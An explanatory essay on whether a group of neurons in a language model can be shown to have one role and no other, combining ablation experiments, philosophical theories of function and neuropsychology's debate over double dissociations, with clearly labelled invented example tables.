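# Testing whether a group of neurons in a language model has one role and no other

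## What the claim says

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions become good, and the model gains abilities that no engineer wrote rules for, such as making a verb agree with its subject, adding two-digit numbers, and writing French. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, try to find out which parts of a model an ability depends on. They often report that some group of neurons is "for" grammar or "for" arithmetic. The strong form of this claim is that the group has a distinct role that people can describe, and that it has no other role that anyone can find.

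*Functional specificity in the human brain* (2010) recounts how researchers have disputed a similar claim about the brain for nearly two centuries. One side holds that the brain consists of highly specialised components, the other that it is closer to a general-purpose device in which each component takes part in many processes. The claim is easier to test in a language model, because an experimenter can record every neuron, switch off any set of them and then restore them.

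### Layers, the stream and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that later work has largely adopted. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

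A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), then works on each token's vector separately. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as

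h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

The neurons sit inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, which yields a much longer list of numbers. It applies a nonlinear function to each number in that list, then multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron. Because the last multiplication is linear, the output of the block is a sum with one term per neuron, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out:

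FeedForward(h′) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, a single number that depends on the text, vᵢ is a fixed vector learned in training, and b is a constant. So a neuron has an input side, the patterns that make its activation large, and an output side, the direction in which it pushes the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that the input side captures a pattern in the text and the output side represents the tokens likely to follow it. For example, a neuron might become active after a plural subject and make "are" more probable than "is". Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with an uninformative or misleading value, such as zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do.

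Claims about neurons have a technical justification that claims about individual numbers in the stream lack. One could rotate the coordinates of the stream, and adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no individual number in the stream has special standing. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. The choice also affects the size of circuits, which are small parts of a model's computation meant to account for its behaviour on one task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), circuits built from neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the numbers in the output of the block, and about a hundred neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement on a standard test.

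Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model with some 32 billion weights, has 64 layers, according to its developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, lists the model for comparison and gives 27,648 neurons for each feed-forward block. The model therefore has 64 × 27,648 = 1,769,472 neurons, and a group can be any subset of them. Han, Andreas and colleagues studied this model among others in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They mostly worked with the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to a task, which is about 1,770 neurons in this model.

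### The two halves of the claim

The positive half of the claim is that the group does something describable, and evidence for this can be quite direct. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports experiments on models whose layers contain many separate feed-forward blocks, only a few of which process any given token. Ablating the 10% of neurons in these blocks that ranked highest for computer code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, while ablating the same number of low-ranked neurons did little harm. The high-ranked neurons are clearly necessary for code, but there is reason to doubt that they are necessary only for code, because the experimenters kept neurons in the code group even if they also ranked high for other subjects.

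The word "describable" limits which groups of neurons can satisfy the claim. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may represent things people have no words for. A group could do one job every time and still fail the positive half of the claim because nobody can state what the job is.

The negative half of the claim is that the group does nothing else that can be found. One well-chosen task can support the positive half, but the negative half covers everything the model can do, and no one has a list of that. In practice, an experimenter has to test a finite version: for a list of tasks T and a threshold δ, removing the group lowers the score by at most δ points on every task in T except the target. A different T or δ may change the verdict on the same model.

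The dependence on T also arises in brain imaging, where each experiment probes only a few mental processes. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* gives the example of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain. Researchers often study it in connection with spatial attention, but it is also active during mathematical processing, cognitive control, social cognition and language. A researcher who tried only attention tasks might call it an attention area. The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things.

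The threshold δ is partly a matter of statistics. A test contains a limited number of questions, so a small loss can disappear in the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and an intact model and its ablated copy are such a pair. If one accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants to catch a real difference 80% of the time, the number of questions needed is

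n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

where ω² measures how much the difference between the two scores varies from question to question. With ω² = 1/9, a value Miller uses for illustration, detecting a loss of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Tests of specialisation are often smaller than that. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored each task on 200 held-out questions; under the same assumption the smallest loss that 200 questions could reliably reveal is about 6.6 points. (The figure falls if ablation alters few answers, and rises if the answers vary from one run to the next.) Larger tests have limits too: on a benchmark of a few thousand items, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, a gap of 2 points is frequently within the noise. A statement that a group has no other role is therefore incomplete until it comes with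 the tasks tried and the smallest loss they could have revealed.

Both halves of the claim can be true even if another group has the same role. A set of neurons might do nothing but grammar while a second set, elsewhere in the model, also does grammar. This is easy to overlook because "these neurons are for grammar" is easily misread as "grammar is in these neurons".

How much of the claim needs to be true depends on its use. To explain how a model gets its verbs right, it is enough that the group has that role. Someone who edits the group's weights to change one ability also needs the group to have no other role, or the edit will damage other abilities. Li and Subramani raise this worry about editing methods that alter whole weight matrices, since many tasks may rely on the same matrix. Someone who deletes a group to remove a dangerous ability also needs it to be true that no other neurons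 can do the same job. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

### The damage table

A damage table distinguishes these possibilities. It has a row for each group of neurons and a column for each task. Each cell gives the percentage points of accuracy the model loses on that task when the experimenter ablates that group. In the invented example below, the intact model answers 90% of the questions correctly on each of four tasks.

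| Neurons ablated | Grammar | Arithmetic | French | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar group | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support group | 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Arithmetic twin 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic twin 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both arithmetic twins | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one of ten French groups | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Idle group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by these four columns, the grammar group is specialised. Its specificity, the loss on the target task minus the average loss on the others, is 30 − 1 = 29 points. Ablating the support group lowers the grammar score just as much, but its specificity is zero. It might do something that every task requires, such as keeping the numbers in the stream within a range that later layers can handle. An experimenter who ablated either group and tested only grammar would see a 30-point loss and could not tell which kind of group it was.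 Testing more tasks answers that question, but only for the tasks tested. If a later test of matching brackets in computer code shows a 25-point loss when the grammar group is ablated, the group has a second role, or its one role was broader than "grammar".

The arithmetic twins are redundant because each can do the arithmetic alone. Removing either one changes no score, so their rows match the idle group's. Adding columns does not help. The experimenter has to remove groups in combination, and ten groups make 45 pairs and 120 triples. The order of removal also matters. Once twin 1 is gone, ablating twin 2 lowers the arithmetic score by 30 points and changes no other score, which makes twin 2 look like a specialist.

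In this invented model, French is distributed across many neurons, each of which contributes a little and most of which also serve other abilities. With 200 questions per task, the test can't reliably detect drops smaller than about 6.6 points, so the experimenter would probably find no effect from removing any one of the ten groups and might conclude that none of them contributes to French. Removing the groups one after another, without restoring them, would correct the mistake. If the losses add up, French falls by 3 points at each step and by 30 in total, whereas arithmetic holds steady after the first twin is removed and then drops all at once. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how early researchers disabled units in artificial networks at random, saw performance decline gradually, and called the effect graceful degradation.

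Actual damage tables are larger and less tidy. Han and colleagues took 46 tasks, ablated the most important neurons for each, and scored the model on all the others, which gives 2,070 cells. Averaged over six models, ablating the neurons chosen for one language task lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks outside language by less than half a point, much like the grammar row above. Li and Subramani used six tasks and five smaller models, and compared cells down a column instead. They measured how much more a task's score fell when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the difference was 0.7 points by one method of selection and 5.4 by another, which is close to the pattern of the support group. When they built circuits from single neurons, it was 29.4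 and 26.8 points.

They also found an effect of zero that is hard to interpret. One of their tasks gives the model a sentence about two people and asks it to fill in the name of the one who receives something. Ablating the neurons selected for this task left accuracy on it unchanged. Other neurons may have compensated, or the method may have picked the wrong neurons. Feed-forward neurons may also contribute little to this task, since earlier researchers had traced the same ability in a small model, GPT-2, to attention heads alone.

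## Telling a function from a side effect

A damage table doesn't show why a score falls. Suppose ablating a grammar group also lowers the arithmetic score. The neurons may have a second role in arithmetic, which would make the strong claim about the group false. But the arithmetic loss may be only a side effect of the grammar loss, in which case the claim could still be true. To choose between these explanations, we need an account of what distinguishes a part's function from its side effects. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since the 1950s.

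The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a sound. Every beating heart does both, but only the pumping is its function. Usefulness alone does not separate the two effects. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) cites two critics who pointed out that heart sounds also contribute to health, since doctors use them in diagnosis.

### Function as a contribution to an ability

Cummins ties functions to a style of explanation. One explains what a complex system can do by breaking its capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts, and showing how these combine. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many other things too, but his function on the line is whatever the explanation of the line mentions. Stated exactly, with s for the system, x for the part and A for the explanation:

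The function of a component x in a system s is to do φ, relative to an explanation A of how s can do ψ, if and only if x can do φ in s and A adequately explains how s can do ψ partly by citing x's ability to do φ.

For the heart, φ is pumping and ψ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body. Explanations of circulation do not include the noise the heart makes.

Cummins himself raises the objection that his account may count too many effects as functions. The parts of the circulatory system each make a sound, and together these sounds form a "circulatory noise", to which the heart contributes the throb. Throbbing would then seem to be a function of the heart, relative to an explanation of the noise. Cummins replies that such an explanation has little value. Breaking a capacity down is more valuable when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind,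 so that most of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. He concedes that this is a matter of degree.

The concession matters for neurons. Saying that a neuron makes "are" more probable explains little about why a model produces "are", much as citing the heart's throb explains little about circulatory noise. An account in which some neurons identify the subject, others carry forward whether it is singular or plural, and others select the verb form would explain much more, and would justify saying that each group has a role.

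Cummins also rejects the older view that a part has a function only if the system could not manage without it. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, even though the right one could do it alone. By the same reasoning, each of the arithmetic twins in the earlier damage table has a role in arithmetic, although removing either one changes no score.

### Function as the effect that explains why a part is there

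Larry Wright proposed a different test in 1973. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there (as quoted in Godfrey-Smith, 1993, *Functions*). Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and the sound is a side effect of the pumping. Wright mainly wanted to separate functions from lucky accidents. In an example from Garson (2016), *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, a nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up a pair of glasses, but holding up glasses is not why noses exist.

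Wright's formula assigns functions to things that nobody would say have one, such as a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The small rock stays there because it holds up the larger one, whose weight keeps it from washing away. Ruth Millikan's revision, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, excludes the rock by restricting functions to things that belong to a lineage of copies and have gone through selection. The function of a heart is what earlier hearts did that explains why there are hearts now. But this restriction also excludes much of what an animal learns in its lifetime, which does not come from copying either. Garson therefore requires only that a part did something that made it persist while alternatives in the same population disappeared, as happens when a developing brain keeps some synapses and loses others.

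Cummins's deeper objection is that an organ's usefulness cannot explain why a given animal has it. Mutation produces a new organ regardless of what the organ will do, and selection then only removes the organisms that fare badly. Godfrey-Smith replies that Wright used a broader idea of explanation, in which citing an effect can explain why a thing persists without ruling out every alternative. Cummins's objection has less force for a neural network, because the usual training method computes each change to a weight from the effect that the change would have on the model's errors. What a neuron does therefore partly explains the values of its weights.

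Some philosophers have made this extension explicitly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats the function of a configuration of weights as its role in reducing the error during training, by analogy with natural selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more guarded. It says it is less clear that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but that learning is sufficient on some prominent theories. Garson offers his theory for biological functions, not for those of artefacts, so applying it to language models remains an extension.

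The two accounts also treat broken parts differently. If functions depend on history, it is easy to explain why a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that devices can't always perform their functions. Cummins's definition requires that the part be able to perform its function. Godfrey-Smith answers that one can still call a part defective if it fails to do what other parts of its type do. That answer is harder to apply to a language model, where a neuron may have no clear counterpart in another model.

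Selected-effect accounts have trouble with things that have no history. An exact duplicate of a trained model, assembled by chance, would have the same damage table as the original, but on these accounts none of its neurons would have a function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports a parallel objection about creatures that never evolved. Godfrey-Smith's solution is to keep both notions but use them separately, Cummins's to explain how a system manages to do something and Wright's to explain why a part is there. The duplicate's neurons would then have functions only in Cummins's sense.

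### What ablation can reveal about each

In Cummins's sense, a group of neurons has a function only relative to the ability being analyzed. The same neurons may have the function of tracking plurals in an account of English grammar and a different function in an account of translation. "The group has no other role" then means that the group is not part of any adequate explanation of any other ability.

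In Wright's sense, a group's function is whatever effect training reinforced, which ablating the finished model does not reveal. Godfrey-Smith takes a case from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies that develop in the heat end up smaller, an unavoidable result of their metabolism, and small flies dry out more easily. In a Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the flies are larger where the air is dry, which helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism harms them. Godfrey-Smith argues that adjusting body size is not a function of the metabolism, even where it helps. Similarly, suppose training on English shapes neurons that track plural subjects, and these also happen to help with an invented language that appears only in the test. Ablating them lowers the score on the invented language, although training never reinforced that effect.

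Ablation can also make a function look like a side effect. Training may reinforce an effect early on and later make it superfluous, so that ablation shows no drop in performance. Finding out what training reinforced requires evidence from the training run itself, such as checkpoints saved at successive stages, or from a second run with the relevant texts left out.

Functions of this kind can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds to suit the new use. Developers often train a model first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that this second stage can give the model the new function of producing true statements. A group of neurons might also acquire a new function at that stage.

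Interpretability researchers mostly rely on Cummins's notion of function, whether or not they name him. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that they often infer a component's role by intervening on it and watching the model's behaviour. Such interventions give evidence about what the finished model depends on.

### Why an unrelated task suffers

If ablating a group of grammar neurons lowered a model's score on arithmetic questions from 90% to 50%, the neurons might have a second role, helping with addition as well as grammar.

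But the sums may have been word problems. A model that can no longer work out who gave apples to whom will add the wrong numbers, even if its addition is intact. These errors are a side effect of the lost grammar. They are easy to mistake for evidence of a second role because a good explanation of how the model solves word problems does include the group, though only for parsing, which was its role all along. Similarly, an assembly line can't finish cars or vans if the station that fits the wheels stops, but that station still has only one job. Neurologists face the same difficulty because, according to *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, damage to one part of the brain can impair cognition indirectly, through its influence on a distant region.

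The loss may also be an artefact of the intervention. Ablation can put later layers into a state that no ordinary text would produce, where they may fail at tasks the group never contributed to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but a permanent lesion impairs it only temporarily. The paper's explanation is that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits. A language model does not recover by itself, because its weights stay fixed, and training it further might teach the lost task to other neurons. An easier check is to ablate the group in several ways and distrust any damage that appears with only one of them.

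Ablation can also understate a group's contribution. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later components partly made up for the loss of attention heads, by an amount that varied across inputs. The measured damage therefore depends on both the group and how the rest of the model reacts.

### Changing the format

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and working out in advance which quantities should change when one disturbs it, and which should not. If the grammar group only parses sentences, its loss should hurt sums inside stories and spare sums in bare digits. It should also hurt questions about the same stories that need no arithmetic. If the group adds, bare sums should suffer too. Suppose the invented model gives these results:

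| Test | Intact | Grammar group ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Sums inside stories | 90% | 50% |
| Bare sums, such as 37 + 45 | 90% | 89% |
| Questions about the stories that need no sum | 90% | 52% |

This pattern favours the downstream consequence. It also counts against a general disruption of the later layers, which would probably have lowered the score on bare sums. But it doesn't exclude a second role. A model may add one way when given digits and a plus sign and another way when the numbers are part of a story, and the group could be involved only in the latter.

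### Holding activations fixed

The experimenter can also leave the question unchanged and intervene at two places in the model. This approach builds on the idea of a direct cause. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Millière and Buckner call X a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. Causal mediation analysis applies this idea to a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, by separating the part of an effect that passes through it from the part that takes other routes.

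Here the mediator is a set of later activations that carry the parsed question. The experimenter records them once with the group intact and once with it ablated, and then runs the model with each combination of group and recording:

| Grammar group | Parsing activations from | Sums inside stories |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact run | 90% |
| Ablated | Ablated run | 50% |
| Ablated | Intact run | 84% |
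| Intact | Ablated run | 58% |

Total loss = 90 − 50 = 40 points

Direct loss = 90 − 84 = 6 points

Indirect loss = 90 − 58 = 32 points

Repairing the parse recovers 34 of the 40 lost points, even with the grammar group still disabled. The direct and indirect losses add up to 38 points rather than 40 because the two kinds of damage do slightly more harm together than separately. The direct loss of 6 points could come from a second role, an artefact, some part of the parse that the chosen activations do not carry, or noise, since the test has only 200 questions.

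The result depends on the choice of mediator. If the experimenter holds everything after the group fixed, the group can affect the output only through what it adds directly to the stream. A group in an early layer that did the addition and passed the result to later layers would then show almost no direct effect, even though addition was its role. Copying the whole stream from the intact run causes a similar problem, since the stream may contain a half-finished sum as well as the parse. Restoring both would make a real second role look like a consequence of bad parsing. The experimenter has to restore only the parse, which requires already knowing where the model represents it.

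Holding activations fixed can also reveal a role that ordinary ablation misses. Suppose the second arithmetic twin sits in a later layer and stays inactive as long as the first one works. If the experimenter ablates only the first twin, the second takes over and the total loss is zero. Holding the second at its inactive level as well makes arithmetic fall by 30 points, which is the direct loss.

If both twins are always active, holding one fixed changes nothing, and the experimenter has to ablate both. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice, whose brains prepare a movement in matching regions of the two hemispheres. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal activity soon returned, but after they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

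## What selective damage can prove

Neuropsychologists have long studied patients with selective brain damage to work out what parts the mind has. They cannot choose or repeat a patient's injury, and they rarely have test scores from before it, so they compare the patient's performance on different tasks. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation between them.

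When brain damage impairs one task and spares another, the impaired task may just be harder, and the two may not depend on different parts of the brain. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would infer a separate system for rare words. Similarly, Chater and Ganis (1991) point out in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that many people can walk normally but hardly run, although running uses the same parts of the body.

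Suppose two tasks draw on one resource. The easy task needs 40% of it and the hard task needs 80%.

| Resource left after damage | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 60% | succeeds | fails |
| 30% | fails | fails |

Suppose two tasks rely on the same resource, and the easy one needs 40% of it while the hard one needs 80%. Damage that leaves a patient with 60% produces a single dissociation, in which the patient passes the easy task and fails the hard one. The reverse pattern is impossible, because the patient would need to have less than 40% of the resource and also at least 80% of it. So if another patient does show the reverse pattern, the tasks must differ in something besides how much of this resource they need. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which rules out task difficulty as the whole explanation.

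Davies describes two patients whose contrasting impairments changed theories of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not store new events in long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits. The dominant theory of the 1960s could explain this because it held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied KF, who had a severe head injury. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. The theory could not explain this, and the evidence now favoured models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

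### Comparing the right scores

Real patients rarely pass or fail outright, and with graded scores a single resource can produce something that looks like a double dissociation. Suppose that one task withstands mild damage and then collapses, while the other declines steadily:

| Patient | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Patient A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, even when both have damage to the same resource and B is just more badly injured, doing worse than A on both tasks. Davies, following Shallice, argues that A must also do better than B on task 1 and worse than B on task 2, a pattern called a crossover.

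One resource cannot produce a crossover, provided that having more of it never lowers a score. Let r be the amount of the resource a patient has left, and let f₁(r) and f₂(r) be the scores on the two tasks. Then

if f₁(r_A) > f₁(r_B), then r_A > r_B, and therefore f₂(r_A) ≥ f₂(r_B)

so B cannot be ahead on task 2. In a damage table, testing for a crossover means comparing cells down each column, as Li and Subramani did, as well as along each row. If an experimenter compares only along the rows, two groups that supply the same resource in different amounts can pass for two specialists.

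Even a perfect double dissociation covers only two tasks. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, wanted to know whether the temporal lobes serve vision alone. As Davies explains, that means asking whether other regions also contribute to vision and whether the temporal lobes also do other things. Teuber had evidence that the temporal lobes were not needed for telling objects apart by touch, but none about whether they were needed for recognising patterns of sound. Likewise, when the claim is that a group of neurons has no other role, each double dissociation provides evidence about just one other task.

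### Plaut's reading network

In 1995 David Plaut challenged the inference from double dissociation to separate modules. He used a neural network that he and Shallice had built in *Deep dyslexia* (1993) to model a disorder in which people misread words as others with related meanings, such as "forest" as "tree". *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives the scores of two patients whose reading the network might help explain. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones correctly, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones correctly. A natural explanation for this crossover would be that the brain has separate parts for the two kinds of word.

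The network had no such parts. It had 32 units for letters, which connected through a hidden layer to 98 units for features of meaning. These connected through another hidden layer to 61 units for speech sounds. The network also had "clean-up" units, which exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate pattern towards the meaning of a known word. Each hidden or clean-up layer had only ten units. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

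When Plaut cut connections between the letters and the first hidden layer, the network mostly lost abstract words. When he cut connections between the meaning units and their clean-up units, it mostly lost concrete words. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), random damage in either place could also produce the opposite deficit, depending on which connections it removed. Damage to one set of connections could therefore produce both halves of a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that a double dissociation does not require modules, since every word passed through the same layers and no component was reserved for one kind of word.

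Malharin and colleagues repeated the test on a simpler network with no hidden layers. It had 51 letter units, 113 meaning units and connections among the meaning units, and it learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to this one set of connections therefore produced a double dissociation in the simpler network too. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in almost every copy, so these connections had become partly specialised, though nobody had designed them to.

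### What happens in larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater suspected that such results depend on the size of the network. In Bullinaria and Chater (1993), *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, they trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits, with one exception: if the first four digits were all ones or all zeros, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 the exception. Removing single connections gave this result:

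| Connection removed | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

This crossover double dissociation is strong, but it comes from two connections that happened to matter a great deal. Bullinaria and Chater argue that the crucial units in such a network need not perform any identifiable function. The double dissociation shows that the network is fragile. A brain is presumably less fragile because it has an enormous number of neurons.

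Bullinaria shows why network size matters. Each output unit adds up positive and negative contributions from the hidden units. In a network with 30 hidden units, these largely cancelled out, so many single contributions were larger than the total, and removing one could swing the answer either way. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. In simulations by Bullinaria and Chater, double dissociations disappeared as the networks became more distributed, leaving only single dissociations. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding these small-network effects may take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

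The remaining single dissociations arose because the weight changes from training on one regular item also help other regular items, whereas the changes for irregular items tend to conflict. Regular items therefore end up further past the threshold for a correct answer, and random damage causes errors on irregular items first. This is the same one-way ordering as in the example of the easy and hard tasks.

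Bullinaria sees no real conflict between this and Plaut's result. Abstract words have fewer features of meaning than concrete words, so they rely less on the clean-up units and more on the direct connections. The two parts of the network therefore contribute to the two kinds of word in different degrees, and damage to each part has the effect one would expect. In Bullinaria's view, the remaining disagreement is over whether to call these parts modules, and he suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word.

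This explains the usual results well, but not why damage in one place sometimes had the opposite effect. The network's small size might explain that, since with ten units in a layer, a few chance losses could reverse the effect. The same doubt applies to the simpler network of Malharin and colleagues. Its words have at most four letters, so each meaning unit receives direct input from at most four letter units at a time, and losing a single connection can matter a lot. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that the apparent double dissociations in their network were just the two tails of a bell curve. If enough copies of a network are damaged, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other.

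Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule about large networks. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, their frequency roughly made up for their irregularity. He could then produce a crossover by comparing the removal of hidden units with the removal of connections, provided he chose the right amounts of damage. This requires careful balancing, but he notes that some of the balance may arise naturally in real languages, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

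### Damage that shifts a balance

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, make a more general argument, which does not depend on a few important units. Shallice had set two conditions for a convincing counterexample: each neuron should have little influence before the damage, and nobody should pick the damaged neurons by a complex procedure designed to produce the dissociation. Ganis and Chater built a network to satisfy both. It draws either a spiral or a closed loop by repeating the calculation

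xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ₋₁)

and plotting each value against the previous one. The number λ sets the strength of the feedback. Below 2 the network draws a spiral, and above 2 it draws a loop. Suppose that it uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops, and that many interchangeable units share the calculation.

Damage multiplies λ by some factor. If the damage removes mostly excitatory connections, the factor might be 0.95. The setting for loops then becomes 2.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.95, and the network can draw only spirals. If the damage removes mostly inhibitory connections, the factor might be 1.05. The setting for spirals then becomes 1.95 × 1.05 ≈ 2.05, and the network can draw only loops. The proof about a single resource does not apply because it requires that more of the resource never hurts, and more feedback helps with loops but hurts with spirals.

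Ganis and Chater acknowledge that one such network does not show that realistic ones behave this way, but the example reveals an assumption that is easy to miss. In a companion study, Chater and Ganis damaged a simple electronic memory circuit in every way they considered. The circuit could either repeat a stream of signals or hold on to one of them. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine only holding, and sixteen both. The circuit's input stage and storage stage both took part in both tasks, so it would be wrong to infer from these counts that each task had its own part of the circuit.

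### Evidence without proof

None of this makes dissociations worthless. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed double dissociation to be a proof. They infer the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do, and a better explanation may turn up later. Bullinaria and Chater likewise hold that a double dissociation has the same status as any other data. How far it favours one theory depends on how well that theory predicts it and how well the rivals do. In terms of probability:

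odds after the result = odds before × P(result | separate parts) / P(result | no separate parts)

If separate parts would produce the observed pattern 80% of the time and a shared system would produce it 20% of the time, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of separate parts by a factor of four. In a tiny network, where the pattern easily arises by accident, that factor may be close to one.

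Bullinaria cites KT, a patient with a reading disorder who read all regular words and invented words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. A single network trained on all kinds of word also loses irregular words first when damaged, so KT's case gives little reason to believe in separate routes for reading. Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. A damaged single network would show the opposite pattern, so WB's case is much harder to explain without a second route. Chater (2003) makes the same point about WB's type of disorder in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, arguing that even a single dissociation is strong evidence if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it.

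Chater also warns that a double dissociation does not show that two functions rely on mostly separate parts. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people digest both foods with nearly all the same machinery. A small difference late in the process accounts for the double dissociation.

### From patients to language models

Neuropsychologists have to assume that their patients' minds had the same structure before injury. Experimenters working with a language model don't need this assumption, because they can ablate group A, restore it and then ablate group B in the same model. They need a similar assumption only to extend the finding to another model.

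The experimenter can also vary the amount of damage. If two groups of neurons supply the same resource, the experimenter should be able to remove 10%, 20% or 50% of either one, plot the scores on task 1 against those on task 2, and find that all the points lie on one rising curve. Points far from any such curve are evidence against a single resource. Because ablation is repeatable, the experimenter can also damage many random groups of the same size and check whether the reported dissociation is larger than the extremes among them.

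Choosing which units to damage matters even more. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. A random lesion of ten units would miss all the division units about 5% of the time, but one of 50 units would miss them only about once in five million attempts. Large random lesions would therefore almost never reveal the two modules, while an experimenter who could target the right units would find the modules at once.

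But researchers usually choose neurons for their importance to one task, as in the dissociations that Han and colleagues report, and this violates Shallice's second condition. Among more than a million neurons, such a search may find one group that matters more to grammar and another that matters more to arithmetic, even if the model has no separate systems for them. If the difference holds up on new questions, it supports the claim that the grammar group matters more to grammar than to arithmetic, but not the further claim that the model consists of modules.

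A language model's size does not guarantee that each of its neurons has little influence. Arora and colleagues could control subject–verb agreement with about a hundred neurons. Because so few neurons can have so much influence, parts of a large model could have the same fragility that misled researchers studying small networks.

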